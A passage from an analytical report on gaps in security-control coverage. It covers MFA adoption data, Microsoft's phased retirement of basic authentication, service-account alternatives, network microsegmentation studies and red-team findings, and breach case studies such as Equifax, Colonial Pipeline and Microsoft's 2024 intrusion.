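Okta, which runs logins for many companies, publishes some of the most detailed data on MFA coverage. Liu (2025), in *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025*, found that 70% of workforce users (employees, contractors and partners) at Okta's commercial customers used MFA in January 2025. *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2024* (Okta, 2024) gave 66% for January 2024, but Okta has since stopped counting regulated environments, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

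Multi-factor authentication coverage was 87% in technology companies, 52% in retail and 42% in transport and warehousing. Larger organisations generally had lower coverage. Only 14% of users had a phishing-resistant method, such as a smart card or a key that works only with the genuine website. An attacker with a fake login page can collect and reuse a code that somebody types in, but can't do this with a phishing-resistant method.

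Administrators use MFA more than other users do, and 91% of them used it in January 2024. Okta then made it compulsory for its administrator console, and Liu reports 100% adoption among customers' administrators by August 2025. Few MFA mandates would be easier to carry out, because this one covered a small group using one console that Okta controls.

Microsoft's own figure for MFA adoption in 2024 was 41%, according to ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day*. Even if that figure counts users, as Okta's does, the two companies have different customers, and a company that pays Okta to manage its logins may be more likely to turn MFA on.

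Okta counts a user as covered if they signed in with MFA during the month. The same user may also have opened an old application with only a password, and if that application isn't connected to Okta, the login doesn't appear in the data. The 70% is the share of users who are covered, and the share of login routes that require MFA could be much lower. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* also notes gaps in organisations' MFA coverage, particularly for service accounts.

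### Logins with no place for a second proof

Many older programs use basic authentication, which sends a username and password with each request. The server can accept or reject them, but the exchange has no step for prompting the user. With the newer OAuth-based method, the program opens a login page where the identity provider can require any form of verification. The program then receives a token and never handles the password.

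If an administrator requires MFA on the login page but leaves basic authentication on, an attacker with the password can sign in through an old mail protocol without going through that page. Microsoft reported in 2020 that older protocols were used in more than 99% of password-spray attacks, which try a few common passwords on many accounts, and in over 97% of credential-stuffing attacks, which try passwords leaked from other websites.

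These figures are from before Microsoft closed most of the old protocols in its email service, so the share today is probably much lower. They still illustrate a search for open routes, because nearly all the automated attempts used protocols where MFA couldn't stop them. Microsoft also found 67% fewer compromises in organisations that had turned the old protocols off, though those organisations may have been more careful in other ways.

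### Retiring the password in Exchange Online

Microsoft runs the servers for Exchange Online, its cloud email service, so it could in principle have ended basic authentication there in a day. In 2018 it announced an end date of 13 October 2020 for one protocol, Exchange Web Services, and a year later it set the same date for most of the others (Microsoft, 2019). The main changes to this plan were as follows.

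| Date | Protocols | Microsoft's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Exchange Web Services, which programs use to work with mailboxes | End basic authentication on 13 October 2020 |
| September 2019 | Several more, including POP and IMAP, which fetch mail | End it on the same day |
| By July 2020 | The same | Postpone to the second half of 2021 |
| February 2021 | Any that a customer still used | Postpone with no new date, and promise a year's notice |
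| September 2021 | All except mail submission | Begin switching off on 1 October 2022, whether or not customers still use them |
| September 2022 | The same | Let customers turn each protocol back on once, until the end of December |
| January 2023 | The same | Switch off permanently |
| April 2024 | Mail submission | Remove in September 2025 |
| June 2025 | Mail submission | Postpone to between 1 March and 30 April 2026 |
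| January 2026 | Mail submission | Turn off by default at the end of December 2026, let administrators turn it back on, and announce a final date in the second half of 2027 |

Mail submission, also called SMTP AUTH, is how a program or device submits an email to the server for sending. From the start, Microsoft had left it out of the plan to end Basic Authentication, as MCPmag's *Exchange Online To Lose Basic Authentication Support in 2020* (2019) reported. It gives an intruder less access than IMAP, because it allows sending mail but not reading it. A thief could still use it to send the insurer's customers a fake invoice from a real address, or to check whether a guessed password works.

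Switching off the other protocols took a little over three years from the 2019 announcement. Microsoft planned to begin with customers who had no recorded use of them, which protected many organisations without breaking anything. From October 2021 it also sent customers monthly reports of what they were still using. Microsoft's *Basic Authentication Deprecation in Exchange Online* (2022), published a month before the switch-off, says that some customers still hadn't heard about the change and others hadn't prepared for it. Microsoft gave them an extra three months, then removed the self-service tool for turning the protocols back on, as planned.

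For mail submission, by contrast, Microsoft has repeatedly postponed the deadline. Microsoft's *Exchange Online to retire Basic auth for Client Submission (SMTP AUTH)* (2024) said that there would be no exceptions and that contacting support was pointless. When Microsoft postponed the date in June 2025, its new notice said "Expect no further delays beyond this date", according to Neowin's *Microsoft has an update on Exchange Online Basic Auth removal*. Seven months later Microsoft delayed it again. A customer who paid to replace equipment in time for September 2025 could have waited at least another year, and will probably be less inclined to trust the next deadline.

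### Printers, scanners and scripts

SMTP AUTH kept basic authentication longer than other protocols, and Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Delays Retirement of Basic Authentication for SMTP AUTH* attributes much of the difficulty of retiring it to devices such as multifunction printers and scanners. An office scanner that emails documents to staff has a username and password in its settings. To use OAuth, it needs new software that only the manufacturer can write. Customers who ask about an update often get no useful answer, even though the scanner may work well for another ten years.

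Applications with their own mail code also need changes, which is a problem if the vendor is slow or has gone out of business. Scripts that administrators wrote themselves are easier to change, because Microsoft now supplies ready-made commands that use OAuth and there are plenty of examples to copy. But somebody still has to find the scripts. Microsoft's report on mail submission began to show each sender's login method only in October 2024, according to a dated notice in *Exchange Online to retire Basic Auth for Client Submission (SMTP AUTH)* (2024). By then customers had known about the deadline for six months.

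Some of the recommended alternatives move the old login instead of ending it. Microsoft suggests that a customer with its own Exchange server can let the scanner log in there with a password, or set the server to relay mail from devices without requiring a login. The second option is ambient access, since any machine at an approved address can send mail. Another alternative is a separate Microsoft service for bulk internal mail, which will accept basic authentication until 2028, according to Neowin.

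A small program on the company's network can also accept the scanner's password and then log in to Exchange Online with OAuth, much like a wrapper around a mainframe. Exchange Online no longer has to accept the password, though the scanner still sends one across the office network. For a device that nobody can update, this is probably the best option if the company limits which machines can reach the program.

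### Account recovery

People lose their phones, so a login system needs a fallback way to let them in. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (Büttner and Gruschka, 2024) scores an account much as the weakest-link model would. An account with several alternative logins gets the score of the weakest one, and a login that requires several proofs together gets the score of the strongest proof.

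Suppose a clerk logs in with a password, which scores low, and a security key, which scores high. Together they score high. But if the clerk can also recover the account through a link sent to a personal email address protected only by a password, the whole account scores low. Büttner and Gruschka cite other researchers who tested account recovery on 71 websites, found many insecure procedures, and were able to bypass MFA.

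If the company removed account recovery, a clerk who lost their security key would be locked out. Büttner and Gruschka also score this risk, by counting how many devices a user can lose before losing the account. A spare security key reduces the risk without adding a weak way into the account, but the company has to buy it and the clerk has to keep it somewhere safe.

Microsoft has been working on both problems. Microsoft's *World Passkey Day* (2026) describes strengthening recovery so that it doesn't become a back door. In July, Microsoft (2026) made passkeys the default in Entra ID, the current name for Azure Active Directory. A passkey is a cryptographic key on the user's device that works only with the genuine site. Microsoft is also ending its own delivery of codes by text and voice, but customers who need them can buy that service from another company, so weaker methods will remain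 wherever a customer sees a reason to pay for them.

### Federal smart cards and GitHub's mandate

An order from the top doesn't guarantee that every system will be covered. In August 2004 President Bush ordered a common identity card for US federal employees and contractors, for access to both buildings and computer systems. Agencies had to check each person's identity, issue the card, install readers and then change their applications to require the card. Issuing cards was much easier than getting old applications to use them.

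The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, is the best-known case. Its inspector general reported in November 2014 that over 95% of the agency's workstations required a card to join the network, but none of its 47 major applications required one. In June 2015 the agency disclosed that intruders, who had used a contractor's stolen login, had taken the personnel records of about 4.2 million people.

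The White House then gave civilian agencies 30 days to improve their logins. By its count, the share of civilian users logging in with a card or something equally strong rose from 42% to 72% by the end of July, and the share of privileged users, such as administrators, rose from 33% to nearly 75%. Agencies had taken almost 11 years to reach 42%, then gained another 30 percentage points in weeks. They could move that fast partly because most staff already had cards, much as Google's years of groundwork sped up its later changes. But the speed also suggests that many agencies could have required the cards sooner and hadn't made it a priority.

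In May 2022, GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, announced that everyone who contributed code would need a second factor by the end of 2023. About 16.5% of active users had one at the time. GitHub began enrolling people in groups in March 2023. Each person got 45 days' notice and could then delay for a week, after which they couldn't use the site normally until they complied. GitHub later reported that about 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 had enabled a second factor. The share of all GitHub accounts would be lower.

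Part of the explanation is that GitHub owned the login page and could enforce the rule automatically, while the federal order depended on many agencies and thousands of applications. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft had just as much control over Exchange Online and still kept postponing.

The other difference is who or what was logging in. GitHub's users were mostly programmers, who have phones and can follow instructions, while Microsoft also had to deal with devices it couldn't update itself, such as other people's scanners. In August 2021 GitHub had also stopped accepting account passwords from the tools that upload and download code. Those tools already used access tokens or cryptographic keys when the mandate arrived, so GitHub could change the login for people without breaking them.

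GitHub's mandate also left a gap, because tokens and keys don't require a second factor each time they are used. The 95% is an achievement, but it covers only contributors' logins, and much of the activity on GitHub comes from programs.

### What service accounts use instead

The insurer's nightly reports start at 2 a.m., when nobody is there to approve a prompt. The company could give the reporting program a second secret, such as the seed an authenticator app uses to generate codes. But the program would have to keep both secrets where it can read them, and an intruder who took over the server would probably get both. The two secrets would therefore work more like one long password than two separate proofs of identity. If the company instead sends the prompt to an administrator's phone, the reports may have to wait until morning.

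The replacements therefore try to make the single proof harder to steal and less useful to a thief:

- A certificate lets the program prove that it holds a private key without sending the key. Microsoft told customers with automated scripts to move to this method when it retired their passwords. As with Google's computers, the key is safest in protected hardware.
- A managed identity removes the stored secret. The cloud platform recognises the program from where it is running and issues it a short-lived token, much like the credentials proposed for AI agents. This requires a program on a supported platform and a destination that accepts the token.
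- A managed service account in a Windows directory still has a password, but the directory generates it and changes it automatically, and no person needs to know it. Old applications can sometimes use one without any change to their code.
- Where only a fixed password will work, the owner can keep it in a vault, accept it only from particular machines, and reduce what the account can do.

Limiting which machines can log in takes little effort and is often worthwhile, but an attacker who takes over an approved machine can still get through. Similarly, malicious code running inside a program can use the program's certificate or managed identity without stealing anything. Microsoft warns that software identities often have high privileges and weak controls. Good credentials fix only part of that problem, and the owner still has to reduce the privileges.

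The insurer's 1990s database accepts only a username and password. The insurer could give the nightly reports their own account with read-only access to claims, and accept that account only from the reporting server. The website would keep the old account, restricted to the web server. A stolen password would then not work from a clerk's PC, and the database log would at least show whether the website or the reports had connected. These changes are not MFA, so an audit that counted accounts with a second factor would show no improvement.

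## Segmentation of old networks in projects, simulations and attack exercises

Restricting a service account to one server stops a thief from using its password elsewhere, but an intruder on a clerk's PC can still contact the database and look for a flaw in its software. Segmentation can block that contact without changing the database.

### Coarse zones and fine rules

CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), a planning guide mainly for US agencies, distinguishes large zones, such as one for all servers and one for staff PCs, from microsegments, which may hold a single application. With large zones, the insurer could stop the clerks' PCs from connecting to the claims database, but every other server could still connect to it. A microsegment around the database would allow only the web server and the reporting server to connect to it.

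Fine-grained rules take much more work than coarse ones. Among 200 servers there are 39,800 possible connections, counting each direction separately, and the rules have to allow or forbid each one. If the insurer sorts the servers into ten groups, it only has to decide which of 90 connections between groups to allow, but an intruder on one server can then reach every other server in that group.

Networks also change after somebody has written the rules. *An Explainable Federated Framework for Zero Trust Micro-Segmentation in IIoT Networks* (2026) lists three ways a rule can refer to a machine: by network address, group or label. A rule for an address can apply to the wrong machine if a new machine takes over that address. A label such as "claims database" can stay with the machine when its address changes, but the rule is only accurate if somebody chose the right label.

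Coarse zones can also let a blocked user reach a server through another machine in the same zone, as *Breaking Ambient Trust* (2026) demonstrates on three virtual machines. A firewall allowed Alice's machine to connect to a server and blocked Bob's. Both machines were in the same zone, so the researchers, acting as Bob, reached the server through Alice's machine with all seven methods they tried. All seven failed when the researchers added their own system, which attaches each user's permissions to that user's traffic. The test is too small to show how well their system would work in a large company, but the firewall would have the same weakness there.

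### From a traffic map to enforced rules

CISA recommends dividing a network in stages, one group of systems at a time. For the claims database, the work might go like this:

1. Staff record which machines exchange data with the database, and ask the people who run those machines whether the list is complete.
2. They group machines that do the same job, such as several web servers.
3. They write rules that allow the connections on the list and forbid all others.
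4. They run the rules in observe-only mode and investigate every connection that the rules would have blocked.
5. They enforce the rules, watch for failures, and keep the old rules ready in case they have to go back.

Enforcement is risky because traffic records can miss rare connections as well as rare jobs. If staff use a backup site only when the main site fails, the company might discover during an outage that its rules block the connection to it.

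The records also don't show which connections ought to exist. If an unknown machine reads the claims database every Tuesday, it could be running a forgotten report or belong to an intruder. An engineer who blocks it may break something, and one who allows it may give an intruder permanent access. Somebody has to find out what the machine is for, which can take longer than writing the rule.

Some products enforce segmentation rules through software on each machine, which can identify the user and the application. CISA warns that this software may not exist for legacy and industrial equipment. Where it doesn't, the owner has to rely on network devices, which often have less information about the user and application.

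A CISA guide describes how one agency divided an existing network. The agency made a detailed inventory, separated broad areas such as data centres and users, and then picked an easy system for its first microsegment. It tested each new set of rules in observe-only mode and with a pilot group of users. Starting with an easy system lets staff practise where mistakes do little harm, but the hardest systems have only coarse protection in the meantime. Another organisation in the guide routed its staff through a central enforcement point and then closed direct access to its applications, with a possible exception for legacy systems that still needed it. That exception would let users reach the oldest part of the network without passing through the enforcement point.

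### Simulations with complete rules

Researchers can calculate the effect of segmentation without risking a live network. *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) models the networks of a university and a care organisation. It compares a flat network, in which every machine can connect to every other, with one that follows the firewall rules of a microsegmentation system. One of the four researchers worked for ditno, which sells such systems.

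| | University | Care organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 300 | 238 |
| Allowed connections, flat network | 90,000 | 56,644 |
| Allowed connections, segmented network | 4,045 | 3,007 |
| Fall in allowed connections | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Fall in connections possible directly or through other machines | 5.6% | 27.3% |

Segmentation removed about 95% of the direct connections. But an intruder at the university who could take over each machine along the way could still get from almost any machine to almost any other, usually in two or three steps instead of one. The average machine could still contact about 13 others, and a random network breaks up only when that number falls to roughly one. Many of the remaining connections were to shared services, such as the directory and the backup system, that so many machines have to use.

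A real intruder can't take over every machine, so for the university the researchers also modelled known software flaws. Segmentation cut the number of shortest attack paths by more than 99%, but the shortest path still took two steps. The calculated risk to the machines fell by only about 20% on average, because the flaws were still there. The paper's summary gives improvements of 60% to 90%, which leaves out these weaker results.

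Two assumptions probably make segmentation look better than it would be in practice. The first is that the network starts out completely flat. Few organisations have such a network, and one that already has coarse zones would gain less. The second is that the firewall rules, from which Basta and colleagues derived the segmented network, cover every machine and are enforced correctly. A forgotten machine with its own connection to the database would not appear in the model.

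Dube (2026), in *How segmented is my network?*, proposes a simpler measure, the share of machine pairs that the rules bar from connecting directly. By checking 97 random pairs, an owner can estimate this share to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, however large the network is. This is a quick way to track progress, but it is much too rough to find one forgotten connection. Dube also notes that the measure doesn't account for movement through several machines or test whether the rules are correctly enforced. Both of Basta and colleagues' networks would score about 95%, even though segmentation fully cut off nearly five times as large a share of pairs in one as in the other.

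Slower traffic seems to be a minor concern. Dube reviews an earlier experiment in which microsegmentation added very little delay and lost no data.

### Exercises against real boundaries

CISA tests organisations' existing network boundaries with red teams, groups of specialists who imitate attackers and report what they reached. It sends a team if the owner of a critical system asks for one.

CISA (2023) reports that in 2022 a red team tested a large organisation with several sites and a mature security programme. The team moved between the sites and reached systems next to the most sensitive ones. The organisation never detected the team, even when it tried to provoke a response. MFA prompts kept the team out of one sensitive system, and it ran out of time before it could enter a second. The boundaries between sites were evidently weak, but MFA on the target system itself worked.

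CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes a red team exercise at another organisation. The organisation kept its internet-facing servers in their own zone, known as a DMZ, but had not properly separated it from the internal network. It also had too little separation between its Linux and Windows systems. The red team crossed both boundaries, took control of the directory for the Windows network and entered several sensitive systems.

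The organisation had relaxed a security setting on a shared file store because several legacy systems needed the looser setting. As a result, one compromised server in the DMZ exposed the files of hundreds of users, including credentials that worked elsewhere. If machines on both sides of a network boundary can open the same file store, it is a route across the boundary that a map of the firewalls might not show.

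The organisation's security staff had already reported the flaw that let the team in, but managers had given it a low priority. After CISA sent a formal warning about the flaw, the staff found much of the team's activity on the Linux systems and removed the team from all but four machines. They challenged little of what the team did on the Windows systems. CISA concluded that the organisation relied too heavily on software that monitors individual machines and had too few protections in the network between them.

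The team never found a way into the network containing the industrial equipment, although it could tamper with data that came from there. Good segmentation may have kept the team out, or the team may have run out of time, since the exercise lasted only about three months.

Both organisations volunteered, and CISA chose which results to publish, so the two exercises can't show how common such gaps are. The 2022 result is still worrying because that organisation had a mature programme and presumably thought its monitoring worked.

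### Isolating medical devices at Veterans Affairs

In 2009, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, ordered its medical facilities to isolate every networked medical device. VA could not simply patch the devices because they need certification, which tightly restricts security updates. In May 2010, VA's chief information officer, Roger Baker, told the US Congress that the department had more than 50,000 of these devices and that malware had infected over 122 of them in 14 months.

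Federal News Network's *New security prescription at Veterans Affairs* (2010) traces the project to an outbreak of the Conficker worm, which spread by itself between Windows computers. VA planned to move all the devices onto separate virtual networks by 30 September 2010 and put them behind firewalls by 31 December. An access control list of permitted connections would govern what each device could contact. Baker told FedTech (2010) that if a dialysis machine needed data from another system, staff would have to work out which connections it used and add them to the list. That autumn VA assured the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee that it would finish by the end of the year.

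In March 2016, more than five years after that deadline, VA's inspector general reported that the department still had no effective way to ensure medical devices were separate from the main network, according to Nextgov's *This Is the Real Threat Posed By Hacked Medical Devices at VA* (2016).

An inspection of a VA rehabilitation centre in southern Oregon shows that it can be hard to agree on which devices need isolation. Eight parts of the network, with 26 medical computers or devices on them, had no access control lists, SC Magazine reports. VA's chief information officer replied that these devices did not meet the definition of equipment that needed isolation, a reading that would raise measured coverage without any change to the network. The inspector general's office stood by its finding because the centre itself had identified those parts of the network as containing medical systems.

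Partial isolation may still have helped. Fierce Healthcare's *How the VA addresses medical device security* reports that VA had about 65,000 networked devices in 2015, only two of which had malware at the time. That count isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of 122, which was a total for 14 months, or about nine devices a month. If staff had needed a week to clean each one, only about two would have been infected at any given moment in 2010 as well.

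The most recent audit is VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). An outside accounting firm tested systems at 11 facilities and in VA's cloud between April and October 2025. It found that VA filtered traffic with extensive access control lists, but that ordinary machines could still reach some medical systems with known flaws. The published report doesn't count the exposed devices. It does point to several causes:

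- The rules let some trusted machines on the general network connect to isolated devices, and some of those machines were themselves insecure. An intruder could go through them, as the researchers went through Alice's machine.
- Several VA organisations shared a local network at some sites, and it was unclear who owned certain devices and had to fix them.
- VA had not scanned everything on its network thoroughly, so its list of weaknesses was incomplete.
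- VA had matched about 95% of its network to a named system, but much of the rest consisted of servers with important functions.

In Basta and colleagues' model, every machine is on the list and every rule works as written. A hospital also has to deal with devices that have no clear owner and rules that deliberately let an insecure machine through. A simulation that included these would come closer to what CISA's red teams found.

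VA rejects the recommendation to restrict access to the devices further. It says its lists already block everything they don't expressly allow and the remaining risk is low. Its description of the lists may be accurate, but the auditors' complaint is partly about what the lists allow. VA has these gaps even though it is one of the five agencies whose zero trust plans addressed all the guidance GAO selected.

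VA nevertheless aims to have newer firewalls around half of its inventoried medical devices by December 2026. By December 2028, it wants every access control list in the isolation system to receive critical updates within six months of their release, which suggests that some updates now take longer. The 2028 target is 18 years after the original deadline for isolating all the devices.

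## What breach investigations say about missing controls

Breach investigators start from a gap that an intruder used, whereas auditors look for gaps that one might use. Investigators work backwards through logs and interviews, so they can often explain how an organisation came to have a control that didn't protect it. In each of these five cases, the organisation had a relevant control somewhere.

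| Case | Control it had | What was outside the control | Why | How long | What the gap allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax (2017) | A device that inspected network traffic | Encrypted traffic | A certificate had expired | About 12 to 19 months | Theft of records on at least 145.5 million people |
| Colonial Pipeline (2021) | MFA on some accounts | An old VPN login | The VPN couldn't do MFA, and nobody was supposed to be using it | Unknown | Ransomware, then a shutdown of the pipeline |
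| Microsoft (disclosed January 2024) | A policy that requires MFA on new systems | An old test account and test application | The team had set them up under earlier rules | Unknown | Access to senior leaders' email |
| Change Healthcare (2024) | A policy of MFA on all internet-facing systems | A remote-access portal | It came with an acquired company | At least 16 months | Ransomware and theft of data on about 190 million people |
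| SK Telecom (2025) | Passwords on its subscriber systems | Unencrypted copies of passwords on other servers | Poor handling of passwords | At least three and a half years | Theft of SIM card data for almost 27 million subscriber identifiers |

### Equifax's expired certificate

Equifax is one of the three large US credit bureaus, which collect information on people's debts and sell it to lenders. In 2017, its website for disputing mistakes in credit reports was part of a system that Equifax had first built in the 1970s.

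On 8 March 2017 the US government warned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a free software package that Equifax's disputes website used. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), which relies largely on Equifax's documents and officials, reports that the company sent the warning to its system administrators, but the mailing list was out of date and the people responsible for the website didn't receive it. A week later Equifax scanned its network for the flaw, but the scan missed the website. Intruders had already found the website on 10 March and confirmed that they could run commands on it.

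The theft began on 13 May. Equifax's dispute website used three databases, but the attackers found a store of unencrypted usernames and passwords that got them into another 48 unrelated to disputes. Equifax had not segmented the databases from one another, so nothing in the network stopped them. The attackers ran about 9,000 queries, many more than normal work would need, but Equifax did not limit how often someone could query a database. They then took the data out in small pieces over encrypted connections.

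Equifax had a device for catching this kind of theft, but it needed a valid certificate to inspect encrypted traffic. When the certificate expired, the device let that traffic through uninspected. On 29 July an administrator making routine checks replaced the certificate and soon recognised signs of an intrusion. Equifax took the website offline the next day, after the attackers had been taking data for about 76 days.

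Official reports disagree on how long the certificate had been expired. GAO says it expired about ten months before the breach. The House Oversight and Government Reform Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) gives 19 months. Part of the difference comes from the end date. By the time the administrator replaced the certificate, it had been expired for a little over 12 months if GAO's ten months end at the start of the theft in May, or between 14 and 15 months if they end at the first intrusion in March.

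That still leaves a difference of at least four months. The two reports may describe different certificates, because the House committee found that Equifax had let more than 300 expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. The committee reviewed over 122,000 pages of documents, while GAO mostly repeated what Equifax officials had told it. But Equifax alleged "significant inaccuracies" in the committee's report, according to SiliconANGLE's *Congress finds Equifax failed to take basic security measures* (2018). Together, the two reports support only a range of 12 to 19 months. On either figure, the certificate expired long before the theft began, so the device missed all of it.

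### Controls that fail silently

Whoever sets up an inspection device has to decide whether it blocks traffic it can't inspect (failing closed) or lets it through (failing open). If Equifax's device had failed closed, the disputes website would have stopped working the day the certificate expired, and somebody would probably have replaced the certificate by that evening. Because the device failed open, the website kept working and customers had no outage to report.

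Failing open can still be the right choice, for instance where blocked traffic could stop a hospital's ventilation. But when the device fails, it needs to raise an alarm that a named person has to answer. Otherwise, staff can't tell from a lack of alerts whether the device is working on a quiet network or inspecting nothing.

Equifax's mailing list and scan failed in the same way, without any visible sign. People who never receive a warning don't know to report it missing, and a scan that misses a flaw gives the same result as a scan of a safe server. Three precautions had stopped working, and Equifax's staff could easily have believed that all three were still working.

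Coverage figures can also overstate how much traffic a company inspects. Suppose 95% of a company's traffic passes through an inspection device that can read only 80% of what it receives. The company would report 95% coverage but inspect only 76% of its traffic. Equifax had over 300 expired certificates, a general problem with certificate management that a list of installed devices would not have revealed.

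The best way to find a silent failure is to send the control something it should catch. At the fictional insurer, a test program could send the wrapper a request every night to reopen a dummy claim. If the wrapper blocks the request and logs the attempt, it is working. If the claim reopens or the log has no entry, someone gets a call. This test takes little effort, but it covers only one kind of request on one route. A register of certificates and their expiry dates would also help, as long as someone is responsible for acting on it.

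### Microsoft's old test account

In November 2023, Russian intelligence officers got into a Microsoft account that didn't have MFA. Microsoft had the technology, skilled staff and a strong commercial interest in looking secure, and its researchers published their study of MFA that same year.

Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024), named after the company's label for the intruders, describes how they got into an account in an old test tenant, a separate environment in Microsoft's cloud with its own users and settings. They used password spraying to guess the account's password. They kept the number of accounts and attempts low and sent their traffic through home internet connections, so that it looked like ordinary users logging in.

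A test account should have led the intruders only to test data, but they found an old test application that had high privileges in Microsoft's corporate environment, where employees have their email. They took it over, created several malicious applications, and created a user account to approve these in the corporate environment. They then used the old application to give the new ones a role that allows access to Exchange Online mailboxes.

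SpecterOps' *Microsoft Breach* (2024) offers a likely explanation of how a test application could have such power. An application in Microsoft's identity system has a registration in its home tenant, and it can also have an account, called a service principal, in any other tenant that admits it. Anyone who can add a credential to the registration can log in as the application in those other tenants. SpecterOps inferred that the test application had a service principal in the corporate tenant, and that the compromised user either had an administrator's role in the test tenant or was registered as the application's owner. Microsoft hasn't confirmed these details, but they fit its description of the breach.

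MFA on employees' accounts would not have helped at this stage, because the intruders were logging in as applications. An application can also keep its access after the owner of a stolen user account changes the password.

Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024. TechTarget's *Microsoft* reports that the intruders had reached what Microsoft called a very small percentage of its corporate email accounts, including some senior leaders' accounts. In March, Microsoft said the intruders had used information from the stolen emails to access some of its source code and internal systems.

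Microsoft says company policy would require MFA if the same team set up the tenant today. That is probably true, but a rule for new systems doesn't protect existing ones. Microsoft did not publish how long the account had lacked MFA or how long the application had held its privileges.

Either of two fixes might have stopped this attack. MFA on the test account would probably have defeated the password spraying. Removing the application's access to the corporate environment would have confined the intruders to a test system, however they got in. The second fix seems more important, because people usually guard test systems less carefully and there are many ways into them. The need for it is also harder to notice, because the application would look unimportant to someone checking the test tenant and would be one more entry in a long list for someone checking the corporate tenant.

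Microsoft now advises customers to audit the privileges of every user and application, particularly those that are unknown or no longer in use. It also recommends limiting applications to the mailboxes they need.

### A VPN, an acquisition and some stored passwords

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In June 2021, its chief executive, Joseph Blount, testified under oath about the attack on the company. He believed that the attacker had used an old VPN profile "that was not intended to be in use" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, transcript, 2022). The VPN had no MFA function (Breaking Defense, *Pipeline CEO Defends Company's Cyber Info Sharing*, 2021). Blount insisted that the password was complicated, but he didn't know how the attackers had got it (Dark Reading, *Colonial Pipeline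 CEO*), and even a complicated password gives no protection once it is stolen.

The attackers got into Colonial's systems on 29 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colonial CEO Defends Hack Response and Offers Lessons Learned*, and Colonial discovered the ransomware on 7 May. Colonial itself then shut down the pipeline to keep the attackers from moving from its office systems to the ones that operate the pipeline, and many filling stations ran out of fuel. If Colonial had been confident that the two sets of systems were well separated, it might have kept the pipeline running. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, much of which the Justice Department later recovered.

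Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between US hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, bought it in October 2022. In May 2024 UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told the Senate Finance Committee that criminals had used stolen credentials on 12 February to enter a Change portal for remote desktop access. UnitedHealth's policy required MFA on systems like this, but the portal didn't have it, and the company was still upgrading the older technology it had acquired. The criminals moved through Change's systems and stole data, then released ransomware nine days after getting in, and UnitedHealth paid them $22 million.

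A company's control coverage can fall as soon as it buys another company, even if its own systems don't change. UnitedHealth had owned the portal for 16 months, and it isn't clear how long the portal had lacked MFA before the acquisition. Sixteen months is short compared with the retrofits in earlier sections, so UnitedHealth's delay in upgrading everything is understandable. But adding MFA to one internet-facing portal, or turning the portal off, is a much smaller job than rebuilding the systems behind it.

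In July 2025, South Korea's science ministry published the results of an official investigation into a breach at SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator. Intruders had planted malware on one of the company's servers in August 2021. They found an unencrypted password there that worked on another server, and used other stored passwords to reach the systems that hold subscribers' data. In 2022 the company found malware on some of its servers, but it didn't report this to the authorities or discover how far the intruders had got. The intruders took subscribers' SIM data in April 2025. As at Equifax, the databases required a password, but an intruder could read it on another machine.

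### Five kinds of gap

These failures fall into several kinds, and some cases involve more than one:

- **Never covered.** The control did not extend to the system at all. Equifax had no effective segmentation between its databases, and SK Telecom had not protected its stored passwords.
- **Excepted and forgotten.** Somebody allowed a system to stay outside a control and nobody reviewed the decision. Microsoft's test account may belong here, but the company's report doesn't mention whether anyone had approved an exception.
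- **Fallback path.** Colonial's old VPN still accepted logins, although nobody was supposed to be using it.
- **Installed but not working.** Equifax's inspection device was in place and switched on, but it couldn't read encrypted traffic.
- **Acquired with another company.** Change Healthcare's portal was outside a policy that its new owner already had.

None of the five cases has been shown to involve a forgotten exception, but such exceptions may not be rare. Google had thousands of users with exceptions and had trouble keeping track of why they needed them. Investigators can tell an exception from an oversight only if somebody wrote the exception down and kept the record.

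Each kind of gap needs a different remedy. A better inventory would help with systems that were never covered and might have turned up Colonial's VPN, but it would have done little for Equifax's device, which was presumably already on the inventory. An expiry date helps with an exception, but not with an old login that nobody has recorded as one. A company that acquires another can look for internet-facing logins before connecting the two networks, which is quicker than waiting to replace the old systems.

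How long a control has been missing is often the hardest fact to establish. Investigators can date an intrusion from logs, but logs don't show when someone should have added a missing control. The certificate at Equifax is an exception because it had an expiry date, but even the official reports on that breach differ by months on how long it had been expired.

### The breaches that did not happen

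All five organisations are in this section because their controls failed, so the cases can't show how often partial coverage succeeds. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a forgotten VPN without MFA, and intruders get in through ten of them in a year. Investigators would find a forgotten VPN in all ten breaches. They wouldn't examine the other 990 companies, so their reports wouldn't show that the risk was only 1% a year.

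A common gap will also turn up in many breaches it didn't cause. If 90% of large companies have an old login without MFA, about 90% of breached companies will have one even if no intruder uses it. Good investigators avoid blaming the wrong gap by tracing the route the intruders took. Equifax could trace that route because the attackers had not damaged or erased the relevant logs.

Even when investigators trace the route attackers took, they can't be sure that closing it would have prevented the breach. The criminals who attacked Colonial wanted money and might have moved on to an easier target. The Russian officers had a particular interest in Microsoft and would probably have kept looking for another way in, although each attempt would have given the company another chance to notice them.

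Witnesses and investigators have their own interests. A chief executive facing lawsuits may prefer to blame one forgotten account than to describe years of underinvestment, and a congressional committee may prefer a simple story of negligence. The technical facts are fairly reliable where logs support them. Explanations of why a control was missing are weaker evidence, because they come mostly from the people responsible for putting it in place.

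To measure how much partial coverage helps, researchers would need to record the coverage of many similar organisations and then count the breaches at each level of coverage. The Microsoft researchers did something similar for MFA on individual accounts. A study of whole organisations would be much harder because each one would have to know what its controls leave out.

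## Surveys of adoption and how they compare with audits

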